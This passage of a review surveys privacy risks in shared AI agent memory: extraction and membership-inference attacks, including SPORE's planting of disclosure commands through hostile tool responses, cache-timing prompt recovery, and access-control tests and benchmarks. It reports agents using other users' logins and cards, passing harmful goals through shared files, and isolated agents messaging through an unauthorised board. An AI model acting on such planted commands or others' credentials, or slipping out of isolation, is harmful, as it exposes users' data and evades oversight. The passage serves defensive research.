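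Partitioning is probably the hardest of the three to break by accident, but it stops the hotel chain's instances from finding R-31 unless the operator keeps general lessons in a common partition. The experiments in *MemLeak* establish the cause and the remedies, but the users were synthetic, so the results don't show how often real customers receive each other's records.

### Questions that draw out stored records

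Some users will try to make an agent repeat what it has retrieved. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, built an attack called MEXTRA that requires only an ordinary user's access. The attacker sends questions and reads the responses, without seeing the store, the code or the model's internals. Asking an agent to repeat its context, as one might ask a chatbot, is not enough, because the agent may respond with an action, such as a click on a shopping page. The attacker's question therefore has to get the retrieved records into an output the agent produces.

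Each question retrieves only the few records that resemble it, so an attacker who wants many records has to ask about many subjects. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of questions in *ADAM*. Their attack estimates from earlier answers what kinds of record the store contains. It then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to help pick questions whose answers are hard to predict, since those answers are more likely to contain something new. They report success rates of up to 100%.

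Lin and colleagues explain that this figure is the percentage of attempts that recover at least one previously unseen record. It doesn't measure how much of the store the attack recovers. If 20 questions each draw one new record from a store of 10,000, the success rate is 100%, but the attacker has only 0.2% of the records. To judge how bad such an attack would be, an operator needs to know how many different records it recovered and how many questions it took.

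Wizwand's comparison page *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* covers EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. The ADAM attack scores higher than MEXTRA with all four language models listed, for example 80 against 55 with ChatGPT-4. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)* ranks the two attacks the same way for an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The score labels are confusing (one column of successes is labelled "Extraction Error"), so the ranking is more informative than the numbers. The scores date from the month *ADAM* appeared and may well come from that paper's own experiments, in which case nobody independent has confirmed them.

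Giving each user a separate memory prevents one customer from questioning an agent about another's records, but it doesn't protect the user from the tools the agent calls. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the attacker controls one of those tools. If the luggage shop's agent used a parcel-tracking service run by such an attacker, each tracking result could contain text designed to make the agent retrieve records from the shop's memory. An ownership check would allow these reads because the shop's own instance makes them.

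The SPORE attack separates the command to disclose records from the search queries that retrieve them, because the command's wording resembles none of the records and so makes a poor query. SPORE plants the command once in the agent's short-term memory. After that, the tool's responses contain only short pieces of text that work well as queries. The attack steers these towards parts of the embedding space it hasn't yet explored, to cover as many different records as possible. It also leaves text in memory that restarts the process later, even in another session, so it can continue past a platform's limit on tool calls. SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records with no limit on how many times a user triggered it, and 47.0% with 20 triggers.

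These results are much stronger than a high share of successful questions because they measure coverage of the store. They depend on the user's agent calling a hostile tool, so the operator has a practical defence in choosing tools carefully and limiting what their responses can cause the agent to do.

The attacker can also be another agent. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues placed private details from synthetic documents in one agent's memory and had an attacking agent try to extract them over several rounds of conversation. They conclude that how much leaks depends fundamentally on how the agents are connected. If an operator restricts access to the store but lets every agent talk to every other, private information can still leak through their conversations.

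Extraction attacks can be detected because they search broadly. *MemPot* adds decoy records that an attacker is likely to retrieve and an ordinary user is not, then uses a statistical test to combine the evidence from successive searches. Suppose, for illustration, that decoys turn up in 1% of ordinary users' searches and 20% of an attacker's. Each search that returns a decoy multiplies the likelihood ratio of attack to normal use by 20, and each search that doesn't multiplies it by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. After seven searches, two of which returned decoys, the ratio is about 138 to 1. An alarm set at 100 to 1 would lead the operator to stop the session at that point, though the attacker might already have retrieved a few real records.

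### Learning that a record exists

The existence of a record can reveal private information. If an employer learns that a debt-advice charity's agent has a record about a named person, the employer can infer that the person probably sought help with debts, even without reading the record. Finding out whether a particular item is in a collection is called membership inference. Researchers first developed it to test whether a given example had been in a model's training data.

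*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) applied membership inference to the databases that language models search, and was by its own account the first work to do so. The attacker has a document and tries to determine whether it is in the database, using only the system's final answers. In a memory store, the software usually rewrites a conversation before storing it, so the exact wording may be gone. *MRMMIA* (2026) therefore has the attacker test a statement, and counts it as a member if a single stored memory fully captures it.

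The attacker asks the agent in several ways to recall the same matter, then combines the responses. Lin and colleagues list three levels of access. The attacker may see only the agent's answers, as an ordinary customer does, or also the probabilities the model gave each piece of text, or also a trace of what the software retrieved.

Combining several questions can turn a weak test into a fairly reliable one. Let the employer start with a 10% suspicion that the person has a record, which is odds of 1 to 9. The test comes out positive for 60% of people who have a record and for 5% of those who don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 60/5:

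(1/9) × 12 = 1.33, a probability of 57%

If a second positive result were independent of the first, it would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Two questions to the same agent about the same person are never fully independent, so the real increase is smaller.

Operators may also find these questions hard to spot. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used natural questions on a document's own subject, which existing defences did not detect. Across its tests, the attack was good at ranking documents in the database above documents outside it. At very low false-alarm rates, where the attacker wants to be nearly certain that a document is in the database, it sometimes found fewer true members than one of the older methods. The attacker also has to know what to ask about, so membership inference mainly endangers people whom somebody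 already suspects and is much less useful for browsing.

### Records that leak after the names are gone

Removing names and account numbers before promotion protects against much of this, but a derived record can identify a person or a project by its subject alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a research group that shares an agent. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent writes the methods and parameters that work best into a common "playbook". When another user later asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarises the playbook and discloses an unpublished line of research.

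The records in this example can identify the first researcher without containing a name. If only one person in the group grows crystals, everyone knows whose settings these are, and the settings may show which material is under study. Bhattarai and Vu offer the case as an illustration and took no measurements. Still, the mechanism is plausible because the agent is designed to save what improves its performance, and that goal doesn't exclude confidential settings.

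An agent can also infer private facts from records that are harmless on their own. Suppose a user tells an agent in March that she is unavailable on alternate Tuesdays. In April she asks it for the bus to 4 Mill Lane, and in May a list of local services gives that address as a dialysis clinic. An agent asked to explain her availability to a colleague could connect the three records and tell the colleague about the dialysis, although the task required only the dates.

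*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) calls this cross-session inference and tests it with MemJoin, a set of 288 synthetic cases. The same model answered ordinary tasks with each of six memory systems, with the full history, and with no history. When an answer didn't disclose the sensitive relation, the tests could distinguish whether the clues had never reached the agent or had reached it but not been combined. How the retrieved memories connected mattered more than which individual details they contained. A filter that inspects one record at a time would miss these connections and approve all three of the notes above.

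The risk that two records together reveal something private grows faster than the store, because the number of possible pairs does. Ten records form 45 pairs and 100 records form 4,950, though most pairs reveal nothing. Agents may also encourage users to add more information. Lin and colleagues cite simulations in which agents repeated or presupposed personal details, and users' replies then reinforced the stored profile.

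A sensitive fact can still leak after it is deleted if related records stay in the store. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026; not the work by Mudgal and colleagues) tested how much a user's remaining records reveal about a fact the user has asked the system to forget. In systems that actually deleted the entry, direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of such facts, but related text that the systems had kept allowed recovery of 18.3%. An operator who tests only with direct questions would badly underestimate the leak.

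A derived record can also be valuable as a whole. Some systems condense documents into a knowledge graph, which lists people, products or diseases and the relationships between them. In tests on medical, agricultural and literary material, *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (2026) recovered up to 90% of the entities and relationships in such graphs from two widely known systems by asking questions. If a firm had spent years working out which components fail together, a graph of those relationships might be worth more than the repair notes it was built from.

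However, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* that summarising information before storing it substantially reduced what an attacker could extract, with only a small loss of personalisation. These findings are compatible, because summarising protects details such as card numbers by removing them, but protects conclusions badly, since a good summary preserves them. The research group would do better to limit the playbook to the people on the crystallography project until they publish.

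Tests of an agent's performance won't reveal these leaks, since a leaked playbook may make its readers better at their work. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) therefore supplements its benchmark's usual checks of whether an agent's task succeeded with a separate layer that measures what the memory retains and whether one user's private facts end up in another user's memory.

### State that nobody planned to share

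Users can share state even when the operator has built no memory store. When many requests open with the same text, such as a support firm's standing instructions, a model provider can cache the computation for that text and reuse it to reply sooner. If the provider uses one cache for all its customers, the speed of a reply depends partly on what other customers have recently sent.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect language models to tools, describes how an attacker can use reply times to uncover another user's prompt from a shared cache. User B sends a guess at how user A's prompt begins. A fast reply suggests that the cache already had that text, so B can extend the guess and try again. In an idealised cache that matched one digit at a time, B could find a four-digit code in at most 40 guesses, ten for each digit, instead of up to 10,000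 for the whole code. Real caches usually match longer blocks of text, so B has to guess a whole block correctly at once. The attack is most plausible when A's prompt is a standard form with one unknown field.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used statistical tests on response times to check whether commercial providers shared caches in this way. They found caches shared across users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timings also provided evidence that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only Transformer, which processes each piece of text using only what came before it. OpenAI had not made this design public. The audit demonstrates that information could pass between customers, but not that anyone used this sharing to steal a prompt, and providers can change their caching at any time.

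Shared files are a more obvious channel. In a study by Das and colleagues (2026), described by Lin and colleagues, researchers gave agents harmful goals and looked at whether the agents passed these on to later agents. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Turning off a memory feature therefore does not remove agents' memory if they still share a folder. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages in July through a board that nobody had authorised.

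### Flaws and incidents in real products

All the extraction rates above come from laboratory tests, mostly on invented data and with the researchers deciding how many questions an attacker could ask. Security advisories cover software in actual use, and the flaws they report tend to be simpler.

OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. Spring AI's chat memory stores messages under a conversation ID. If a developer didn't set an ID, the software used a default, so different users could end up sharing one memory, which could expose one user's data to another. The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, assuming an attacker who works over the network, needs no account and doesn't have to trick the victim into anything.

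OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2943* describes a flaw in software that monitors several agents. The program used each agent's ID to choose where to store its file, without checking the ID properly. Someone who chose a malicious ID could make the program read or write files outside the intended folder, including other agents' instructions and conversation history. According to the entry, this could leak data between users if several tenants shared the system.

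Margalit and colleagues found another such gap in a live memory service on 30 May 2026. An agent meant to see only its own group's records could fetch another group's record by ID, because that route checked only the tenant. The developers fixed it the next day, and all 36 repeated attempts failed. Both groups belonged to the same tenant, so the leak would have been between colleagues rather than customers.

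Each of these is a confirmed flaw, which means that strangers could have seen private data. In an incident, strangers did see it, or the operator has good reason to think they did. OpenAI disclosed an incident in March 2023. A bug in an open-source library that connected ChatGPT to its cache let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. When a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. OpenAI said that the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

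Nobody had attacked the system, and the incident involved neither similarity search nor agent memory. One of OpenAI's fixes was a check that data returned from the cache belonged to the user who had requested it, much like the late ownership check in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments.

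## Rules on who may read a record, and how well they hold

An operator can keep the luggage shop's records away from the hotel chain's guests in several ways. It can give each tenant a separate store. It can keep one shared store and filter records by owner, either before or after the similarity search. Or it can let the model read everything the search finds and instruct the model not to disclose certain records. The table lists these methods from the strongest separation to the weakest.

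| Arrangement | How far another tenant's private record gets | What tenants can still share | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | It is not in the store that the software searches | Only what the operator puts in a common store | The software opens the wrong store |
| Filter before the search | It is in the same database, but the search never ranks it | Any record whose label permits it | One route lacks the filter, or the label is wrong |
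| Filter after the search | The search ranks it, then the software drops it | The same records, though some get crowded out | Too few results survive, or one route skips the check |
| Instructions to the model | It reaches the model's context | Anything in the store | The model discloses it or acts on it |

According to Du, current frameworks for teams of agents mostly give agents either one memory open to all or a closed memory each. Du suggests basing access on role as a middle way, so that a project manager's agent could see summaries of a developer's work but not the code.

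AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already recommends something similar. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to divide memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group. Each division has a path, much like a folder, and the software fills in the current user's identifier when it runs. Separately, each agent's role has permission to open only certain paths, so if a bug makes an agent request the wrong one, the permission system blocks it. Divisions can be shared if the operator names them and grants access explicitly, so R-31 could go into one that all 40 tenants can read. The guidance comes from a vendor describing its own product and includes no measurements, but the principle of two independent checks is sound.

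AIM filters records before the search. Johnson and colleagues put their visibility rule inside the index, so a search never ranks another user's private records. Users don't need separate stores, but the rule protects only records that AIM's classifier has labelled private.

Filtering records after a search is easier to add to an existing product, but developers can think it protects more than it does. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation from the database company Neo4j, warns that one of the company's search functions accepts a session identifier but doesn't filter by it. A developer who compensates by filtering one limited page of results can miss relevant records and still has no real access boundary.

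### Checking the whole scope on every route

Margalit and colleagues state the rule that all these arrangements should satisfy. If a retrieval *r* by agent *a* returns a record *w* with scope *s*, then the agent must be entitled to that scope under the access rules *G*:

*w* ∈ *r* ⟹ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*)

In this design, a scope has nested levels. Each agent belongs to a fleet (a group of agents), and each fleet belongs to a tenant. Suppose the hotel chain has one fleet for reservations and another for billing, and a billing agent records a guest's disputed charge for its own fleet. The software must not return that record to a reservations agent, which belongs to the same tenant but a different fleet. If the software checks only the tenant, it will return the record.

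The store also has to enforce the rule on every way of reading a record, including search, fetching by identifier and bulk export. Even a strict filter on search doesn't stop a program from fetching a record whose identifier it already has.

However, a store that never returns anything satisfies the rule but is useless. A proper test therefore counts both leaks, where a record reaches a reader who isn't allowed to see it, and misses, where a permitted reader fails to get a record.

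### Permissions that change over time

Employees change jobs and customers close accounts, so a list of readers fixed when a record was written soon goes out of date. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking current permissions at each read instead. The system has a private tier, which only the originating user can see, and a shared tier. Two graphs hold the current permissions. One links each user to the agents that user may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as databases and tools.

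Every record carries a fixed history of the user, the agents and the resources that contributed to it. When user *u* works through agent *a*, record *m* is available only if

Agents(*m*) ⊆ Agents(*u*, *t*) and Resources(*m*) ⊆ Resources(*a*, *t*)

A user can read a record only if they currently have access to every agent that helped write it, and the agent they are using currently has access to every resource the record draws on.

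Suppose the hotel chain's billing agent writes a note after consulting the booking database and the payment account. Tom, a receptionist, may call both the billing agent and the front-desk agent, but the front-desk agent can use only the booking database. Tom can get the note through the billing agent but not through the front-desk agent, because the note draws on the payment account. If his manager removes his access to the billing agent, the note stops appearing in his searches, even though no one has edited it.

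The formula does not include the two tiers, so the software has to keep private records private through a separate condition. The formula is also too strict for R-31. Instance 212 learned the lesson in R-31 by using the luggage shop's payment account, which no agent at another tenant may use, so the rule would hide the record from the other 39 tenants. If the operator instead listed the payment software as a single resource shared by everyone, the rule would let other tenants read R-31, but it would also let them read a note about a particular customer's refund.

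Rezazadeh and colleagues allow a record to be redacted and anonymised when it enters the shared tier, but redacting the text doesn't change which resources its writer used. An operator would also need someone authorised to issue the cleaned lesson as a new record with a wider label.

Rezazadeh and colleagues say that adherence to their policies is provable and that every memory operation can be audited. Such a proof assumes that the graphs and labels are correct. For example, a customer could type a card number into the chat, and the agent could copy it into a shared record that lists only the product manual as a resource. Everyone entitled to use that agent and the manual could then read the card number, even though the system had followed its rule.

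### Whether a flow of information suits its context

Permissions specify who may read which records, but whether a reader should receive a fact also depends on what it will be used for. If a hotel guest tells reception about a severe nut allergy, reception should pass this to the kitchen agent before dinner, but not to the marketing agent for selling the guest special snacks, even though both agents work for the same tenant and may both have access to guest profiles.

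The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this way of thinking contextual integrity in a 2004 law review article. In this view, privacy depends on whether each flow of information fits the norms of its setting, not on whether the information stays secret. The usual description of a flow has five parts: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. In the hotel example, changing the recipient and the terms makes an acceptable flow unacceptable.

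Margalit and colleagues use contextual integrity to reason about whether a memory should pass from one agent to another. They cite earlier tests in which capable language models disclosed information in contexts where people would have withheld it.

The idea explains what access rules are for better than it explains how to enforce them. Norms are often unwritten, and people disagree about them. An operator can turn clear norms into fixed rules, for example by labelling health details "for guest safety only", but this works only if agents state their purpose truthfully when they ask for the details. A person or a model has to judge each case where the norm is unclear.

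### A test of a live service

Margalit and colleagues tested the full-scope rule on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Several of them work for Caura.ai and built the service, so this is not an independent audit. But they published their test software and logs, and prominently reported results that reflect badly on their product.

The test used four fleets of six agents in a single tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, for 192 attempts in all. Of these, 28 were legitimate, because all six members of a fleet could read its fleet secret and only the agent that wrote an agent-only secret could read it. The service should have refused the other 164.

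All 164 of the agents' attempts to fetch secrets by identifier succeeded. These were not violations, because the test program used a tenant-wide key, which carries no agent's identity and is meant to open everything the tenant owns. But if a developer gives each agent a copy of that key for convenience, the fleet and agent scopes no longer restrict any agent.

Margalit and colleagues tested the narrower scopes by issuing keys to individual agents, and found the flaw mentioned earlier, a route that checked only the tenant. In MemClaw, only agents at trust level 2 or above may read other fleets' records, but an agent at level 1 fetched one by its identifier. The service had correctly identified the agent but did not use that information when deciding whether to allow the read.

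The developers have since closed this gap, so nobody can reproduce it, and the only evidence for it is one dated attempt and an inspection of the code. After the fix, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents failed, while all 36 by level 2 agents succeeded, as they should. The failures are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 9.6%. The service now responds to a forbidden request as if the record did not exist, so the reader cannot use the response to confirm that it does.

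The search results are harder to interpret. Each search named the agent's own fleet as a filter, yet 72 of the 164 out-of-scope attempts returned the secret. These searches also used the tenant-wide key, so they show that the filter was unreliable, not that an agent without permission got past an access check. In a separate test of whether new records reach the right agents, one agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet. Two agents outside the fleet searched for each fact and found none in 80 searches. The facts were searchable, since three agents inside the fleet found them in 117 of 120 attempts.

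Margalit and colleagues don't explain why one test found so many leaks and the other none. Chance is an implausible explanation, because if each search had a 44% risk of leaking, the probability of 80 searches without a leak would be less than one in a billion billion. Delay is also implausible, since the writer stored all 40 facts before anyone searched, and a separate measurement found that new records became searchable within about two seconds.

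Search may have returned the fleet secrets to all 24 agents and the agent-only secrets to nobody, which would produce exactly the observed counts. Each of the four fleet secrets would have leaked to the 18 agents in other fleets, making 72 leaks. The four owners of agent-only secrets would not have received their own secrets, which would account for the 4 times out of 28 that search failed to return a secret to an entitled reader.

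This is an inference from the totals, and Margalit and colleagues attribute the misses to similarity ranking. The 40 facts in the propagation test also had fleet scope, so the inference holds only if the two tests differed in how they labelled the records or applied the filter. The published logs record every attempt, so someone could check. Until then, the 80 clean searches are weak evidence that MemClaw's search enforces fleet scope, particularly as the repeat test covered only fetching by identifier.

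The study also did not measure the boundary between tenants, because all the agents belonged to one tenant. For the firm with 40 client companies, that boundary is the most important one.

### Leaving disclosure to the model

Some operators in practice have to rely on the model's judgement because their access rules depend on relationships and circumstances that nobody has put into a database. *GATEMEM* (2026) is a benchmark for this situation, with 91 invented episodes set in hospitals, offices, universities and households. An average episode has 223 turns and 13 people, who all write to and query one assistant's memory. During an episode, facts change, people gain and lose permissions, and some ask the assistant to forget things.

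At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, a named person asks the assistant a question. Three figures summarise the answers:

- *U* is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers fully and correctly;
- *A* is the share of unauthorised requests that obtain protected information;
- *F* is the share of attempts to recover deleted information that succeed.

The overall score multiplies the success rates:

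score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

The best result in any setting came from GPT-5.4 on the medical episodes, with the whole history pasted into its context. It answered 91.4% of legitimate requests, leaked protected information in 10.4% of unauthorised ones and disclosed deleted information in 2.3% of recovery attempts:

0.914 × (1 − 0.104) × (1 − 0.023) = 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977 = 0.800

The published score is 80.1%, and the small difference comes from rounding the inputs.

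An assistant that answered 80.1% of legitimate requests and never leaked anything would get the same score. Most hospitals would much prefer it to one that gives protected details to about one unauthorised person in ten, so an operator should look at the three components as well as their product.

Every system in the benchmark received the access policy and the requester's verified identity in its prompt. The long-context setup also gives the model all the turns and relies on it to withhold what the requester may not read. Plain retrieval gives the model only the 20 most similar turns, and policy-aware retrieval also takes the requester and the access rules into account when selecting turns. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

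| Setting | Method | Legitimate requests answered | Unauthorised requests that leaked | Deleted information recovered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| | Plain retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| | Policy-aware retrieval | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Office | Whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| | Plain retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
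| | Policy-aware retrieval | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| Education | Whole history | 85.6% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 68.8% |
| | Plain retrieval | 32.8% | 12.8% | 32.8% | 19.2% |
| | Policy-aware retrieval | 22.2% | 9.4% | 16.1% | 16.9% |
| Household | Whole history | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0% |
| | Plain retrieval | 51.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| | Policy-aware retrieval | 39.1% | 14.7% | 14.1% | 28.7% |

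Policy-aware retrieval leaked less to unauthorised people than plain retrieval in all four settings, but outside the office setting it was much less useful. On the medical episodes, it cut leaks from 25.0% to 10.9%, but correct answers to legitimate requests fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one example with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, policy-aware retrieval withheld the current medication list from a pharmacist who was entitled to see it.

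The policy-aware method in the *GATEMEM* benchmark was probably not a hard filter, so the results don't show that filtering before the search still leaks 10% to 20% of the time and makes the assistant much less useful. *GATEMEM* describes the method in two ways. In one passage, the method filters by requester and policy before taking the top 20 turns. In another, it uses this information to draw the model's attention to the access rules, without a dedicated governance mechanism.

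The results fit the looser description better. A hard filter that removed every turn the requester wasn't entitled to see would have left the model little to leak except what it could infer. A complete filter would also have been hard to build here, because people grant and withdraw permissions in ordinary sentences, and one turn can contain both a permitted appointment time and a forbidden diagnosis. We therefore can't learn much from the benchmark about how well a true hard filter protects a store with clear labels, or how much less useful it makes the store.

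Many leaks came from indirect questions. In a medical example, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was the dermatology one or the one for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its answer as redacted, then confirmed the infection. Attackers can recover deleted information in a similar way, by guessing it and asking whether the guess is correct.

These failures after deletion varied widely between models. With GPT-5.4, plain retrieval disclosed deleted information in 7.9% to 32.8% of attempts, depending on the setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, it did so in more than 60% of attempts in every setting. Policy-aware retrieval usually helped, but it did worse than plain retrieval on the household episodes with GPT-5.4. Mem0, the memory product, kept the rate between 5.6% and 15.0% with GPT-5.4, but it answered no more than 40.3% of legitimate requests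 in any setting. The benchmark tests only what an assistant will disclose, so even a perfect result would not show that the operator had erased the data.

Giving the model the whole history produced the best score in most comparisons, partly because a model needs evidence to withhold information as well as to provide it. If retrieval misses the message in which a patient withdrew her brother's permission, the model has no reason to refuse him. But an average episode is only about 5,200 tokens long, which fits easily in a modern model's context. The combined records of 500 instances would not fit, and pasting them in would expose everyone's data in every conversation. That makes the approach unsuitable for the support firm, though it may suit a household.

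### What an agent does with another user's record

When a foreign record does reach an agent's context, the agent may ignore it, disclose it or act on it. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied how often agents act on it, using credentials as the example. They worked in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps with 99 invented users, and divided the risk into three parts:

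P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(account change, given use)

In one test, a single store held 763 past logins from all the users, and the software retrieved five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the notes included another user's login. The rate never fell below 28.9% across 54 ways of writing, searching and retrieving notes. Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

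But agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used them in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

Misuse became common when two conditions held together: the user's own login was missing from memory, and a single foreign login appeared there as if it were the user's. So and colleagues created this situation deliberately, under a heading that described the contents as credentials from "my previous sessions". Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks each. DeepSeek used it in 31 and changed the other person's account in 10 of those, so its rate of harm was

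1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35, or about 29%

Checks of task success can miss an agent's misuse of another user's data. In one run, the agent bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

When notes about earlier sessions named the session's owner, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The position of the name also mattered. A tag with the owner's name at the end of a credential record eliminated misuse for Grok 4.7 but hardly helped Claude Sonnet 5, which still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 tasks, compared with 31 without the tag. A general instruction to use only the requester's own credentials was much less effective than a name next to the credential, reducing DeepSeek's misuse from 31 tasks to 13.

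The protection depends on each note naming the right owner. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used another user's login in 13 of 35 tasks and Sonnet in 19. When the false name came at the start of a credential record, the counts were 32 and 30. Software should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session when it writes the note. Identifying the owner later is unreliable, because a language model with a list of the users could do so for only 69% of unnamed notes, and for none where the username was a phone number.

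So and colleagues designed the high-risk test to isolate the effect of wording, not to measure how often deployed agents misuse accounts. When memory held only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks if the notes named the logins' owner.

Credentials should not be in a shared store, but the same confusion could arise with a delivery address or a refund limit. Recording the owner takes little effort and is worth doing in addition to filtering out other people's records. *Who Remembers What?* likewise warns that the low leakage in its tests does not justify a shared memory without access control. It adds that a deployed store would need users' consent before sharing what an agent learned from them, and a way for them to inspect and delete it.

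### What differential privacy can add

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much an output can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

P[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

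With a small ε, the output is almost equally likely whether or not that person's data are included.

A lookup of individual records can't satisfy differential privacy and remain useful. If the luggage shop's store has a note that a customer is owed £140, a correct lookup returns it with probability close to 1. If the note isn't there, that probability is 0, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality. Adding enough noise to hide whether the note exists would make the lookup useless to the instance handling the refund. Differential privacy also doesn't specify who may read the note, so it can't replace access control.

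Differential privacy works much better for statistics drawn from many records. The firm might publish how many refunds failed with R-31 last month, adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, the standard choice for counts. With ε = 0.5 and at most one refund per customer, the noise changes the count by 2 on average, so a reader might see 310 instead of 312, a difference too small to matter.

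The guarantee also limits membership inference. If an employer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that somebody is in the data (odds of 1 to 9), one such statistic can raise those odds by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The employer's estimate then rises to no more than about 15%.

The protection weakens as the firm publishes more, because the ε values add up. Twenty statistics at 0.5 each give a total of 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. The firm also has to decide whom it is protecting. If the luggage shop accounts for up to 60 of the failed refunds and the firm wants to hide the shop's whole contribution, it needs 60 times as much noise, which means an average error of 120 in a count of 312.

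A differentially private summary is least useful for lessons that only one tenant has learned. While only instance 212 has encountered R-31, the summary has to look almost the same as it would if the luggage shop had never reported the code. To share that lesson, the firm has to check and clean the record itself.

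## How honest mistakes spread through shared memory

A record can do harm even when nobody has attacked the store and the record is shared only with people entitled to read it. Suppose an analyst at the luggage shop asks an instance how many refunds the shop made last year, and says she means the past 12 months. The instance writes a database query for that period and saves it with the question. When the shop's accountant later asks for last year's refunds, meaning the calendar year, another instance may find the saved query, reuse it and give him the wrong total.

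### Records that are right for one user and wrong for another

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this failure unintentional cross-user contamination. A record is valid for the user it came from, but the agent reuses it outside its original context and spoils another user's result. They distinguish three types:

- semantic contamination, where the agent carries over one user's meaning of an ambiguous term, such as "last year";
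- transformation contamination, where it carries over a way of processing data, such as rounding costs or reporting a count only as "zero" or "nonzero";
- procedural contamination, where it carries over a way of doing the work, such as counting each patient once when the next user wants every procedure counted.

The tests used two research agents, both running GPT-4o. One was EHRAgent, which writes code to query health records and keeps past questions and solutions as examples. It worked on two public databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where every user's conversation stayed in one shared context. In one Slack case, a user agreed with the agent that #general was only for official announcements. When a later user asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, the agent posted it in #random,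 where it reached half as many people.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions by hand, each reasonable for its original user. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent got right without it, and ran every pair three times. The convention changed the outcome in 57.4% of runs on Slack, 59.6% on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU.

Yang and colleagues tested no commercial products, although some blog posts present this range as a finding about such products. Their figures also don't estimate how often users of any system get contaminated answers. EHRAgent's store held only five entries, of which it retrieved four for each question, and the researchers chose similar questions so that it would find the convention. The rates therefore describe roughly how often the agent errs once it has retrieved an unsuitable convention. If the support firm's agent retrieved such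 a convention for 2% of questions and misapplied it in 60% of those cases, 1.2% of its answers would be wrong, or 600 a day if the firm handled 50,000 questions daily. The experiment also left out any task that the agent failed on its own, so it could not show how often another user's record helps.

Users would not notice many of these errors. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, whose tables are more complicated, the borrowed code broke more often, and in 41% of failures the agent gave no answer, which at least alerts the user.

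Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each interaction before storing it, keeping the general task and removing local preferences, definitions and procedures. If the model couldn't safely separate the two, the software stored nothing. The table shows contamination rates before and after this change.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |
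| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |

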